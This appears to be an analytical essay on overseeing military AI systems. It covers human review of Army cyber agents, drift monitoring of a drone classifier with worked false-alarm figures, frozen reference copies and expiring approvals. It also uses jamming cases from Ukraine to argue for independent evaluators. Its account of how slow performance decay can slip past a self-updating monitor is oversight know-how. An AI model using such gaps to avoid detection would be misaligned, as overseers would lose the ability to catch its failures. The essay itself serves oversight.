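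The US Army is trying a less mathematical approach with AI agents on its computer networks. Army Cyber Command began using agents in a few roles in April 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), and now wants them to cover every role on a cyber protection team. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that people check the agents' work daily, retrain the agents if necessary and decide which tasks still need a human check. For now, a person stays involved in all of the agents' work.

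This is a sensible way to begin, and a network team, unlike an artillery crew, can often undo a mistake. But the staff who train the agents also decide when to trust them. People who work beside an agent every day may stop checking it carefully, so an outsider should help set the standard for giving it more freedom before the results come in.

### Drift and approvals that expire

After releasing a system, the army has to monitor it for drift, or changes in performance, by comparing its behaviour with a baseline from earlier tests. On a dry day, one drone passes about 400 civilian vehicles and, at a baseline false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, should flag about 20 of them. The brigade could set an alarm at 34 flags, which chance alone would trigger less than once a year. If the false-alarm rate rose to 15 per cent, the drone would flag about 60 vehicles and trigger the alarm that day, but if it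 rose to only 6 per cent, the drone would flag about 24 and the brigade might not notice for weeks.

The alarm counts all flags because nobody knows at the time which ones are mistakes. Forty flags could mean a broken classifier or an approaching armoured column. A drone that has stopped recognising camouflaged lorries will produce fewer flags, so the failure looks like a drop in enemy activity.

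Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of each agent as testers approved it, with its original memory. The army would regularly give that copy a sample of the live agent's inputs and compare the results. A growing difference would show that the live agent had moved away from the approved version, but not which of them was right, since the live agent may have learned something useful. They also warn against monitors that keep updating their own baseline, because slow decay can become part of the baseline and go unnoticed.

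A monitor achieves little unless somebody has to act on its alarms, so Richard and colleagues want approvals to carry expiry conditions and a named owner. The drone's approval might lapse after 90 days, after any retraining, or when the alarm sounds twice in a week. They also point to change-control plans like those for medical devices, where a regulator approves in advance a limited range of changes the manufacturer may make. Under such a plan, an army could let the drone's maker adjust brightness settings but not retrain the classifier.

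Approvals may need to expire even if nobody touches the software, because an adversary's adaptation can make a weapon less effective. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, it hit them 6 per cent of the time. The shell contains no learned model and had not changed, but an approval based on the first figure would have been badly out of date.

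Every expired approval creates work for testers. If 100 systems each needed a new evaluation every 90 days, a Pentagon test office with 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026 would have to complete more than one a day. An army without enough testers would have to stop using useful equipment or renew approvals without retesting. It would do better to set short expiry dates only for systems whose errors could kill, and keep the other approvals in force until a monitor or a user reports a problem.

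### Learning from combat

Supporters of rapid fielding can argue that war is the best test because no test range has a real enemy. The UK Ministry of Defence calls testing in the field, including on operations, "underutilised".

*American Drones Fail to Turn the Tide in Ukraine* (Heather Somerville and Brett Forrest, Wall Street Journal, 2024) reports that Skydio, a Californian company whose drones use AI to navigate, sent hundreds of them to Ukraine early in the war. Russian jamming sent drones off course, and Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, admitted that the model had not done well at the front. The company's staff visited Ukraine repeatedly, then built a new drone that withstood jamming better.

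Skydio learned things at the front that it had not learned on an American test range, and Ukrainian soldiers lost drones they were relying on in the process. But the case also supports better testing beforehand, because jamming was a predictable danger and a range with strong jammers might have exposed the drones' vulnerability to it.

Combat also exposes some failures more clearly than others. It is easy to see that a drone has flown off course, but often much harder to establish what a target really was. Video may show a lorry burning without showing who was inside, and the enemy controls the ground where an investigator would have to look. Missed targets may leave no record. Suppose there are 20 military vehicles on a road and the drone finds only the ten that are not camouflaged. If the brigade strikes and confirms those ten, its records will show ten correct targets out of ten.

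Combat use doesn't reveal rare failures quickly either. Twenty drones that together pass 8,000 vehicles a day would take about four months, on average, to make an error that occurs once in a million vehicles. The manufacturer would have changed the model four times by then. An army that pooled the records of 1,000 drones would see such errors sooner, if people recognised and reported them. Units have reasons not to report a strike on the wrong vehicle, so someone outside the unit needs access to the video.

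Later users learn from failures that harm the first users and the civilians around them. Ukraine's soldiers may accept that risk because they are defending their country and often have nothing better. A peacetime army has less reason to ask anyone to accept it, and has no combat to learn from.

Evidence from service therefore arrives too late to replace the first test, but it is the only evidence that can keep up with a model that changes every month. The brigade could start with a version that independent testers have flown past 800 civilian vehicles, run each update silently for a week, and then install it on two drones before the rest. The manufacturer can collect most of the data. Because the manufacturer and the brigade would both prefer a short list of mistakes, an evaluator who works for neither should receive the raw video and decide what counts as a mistake.
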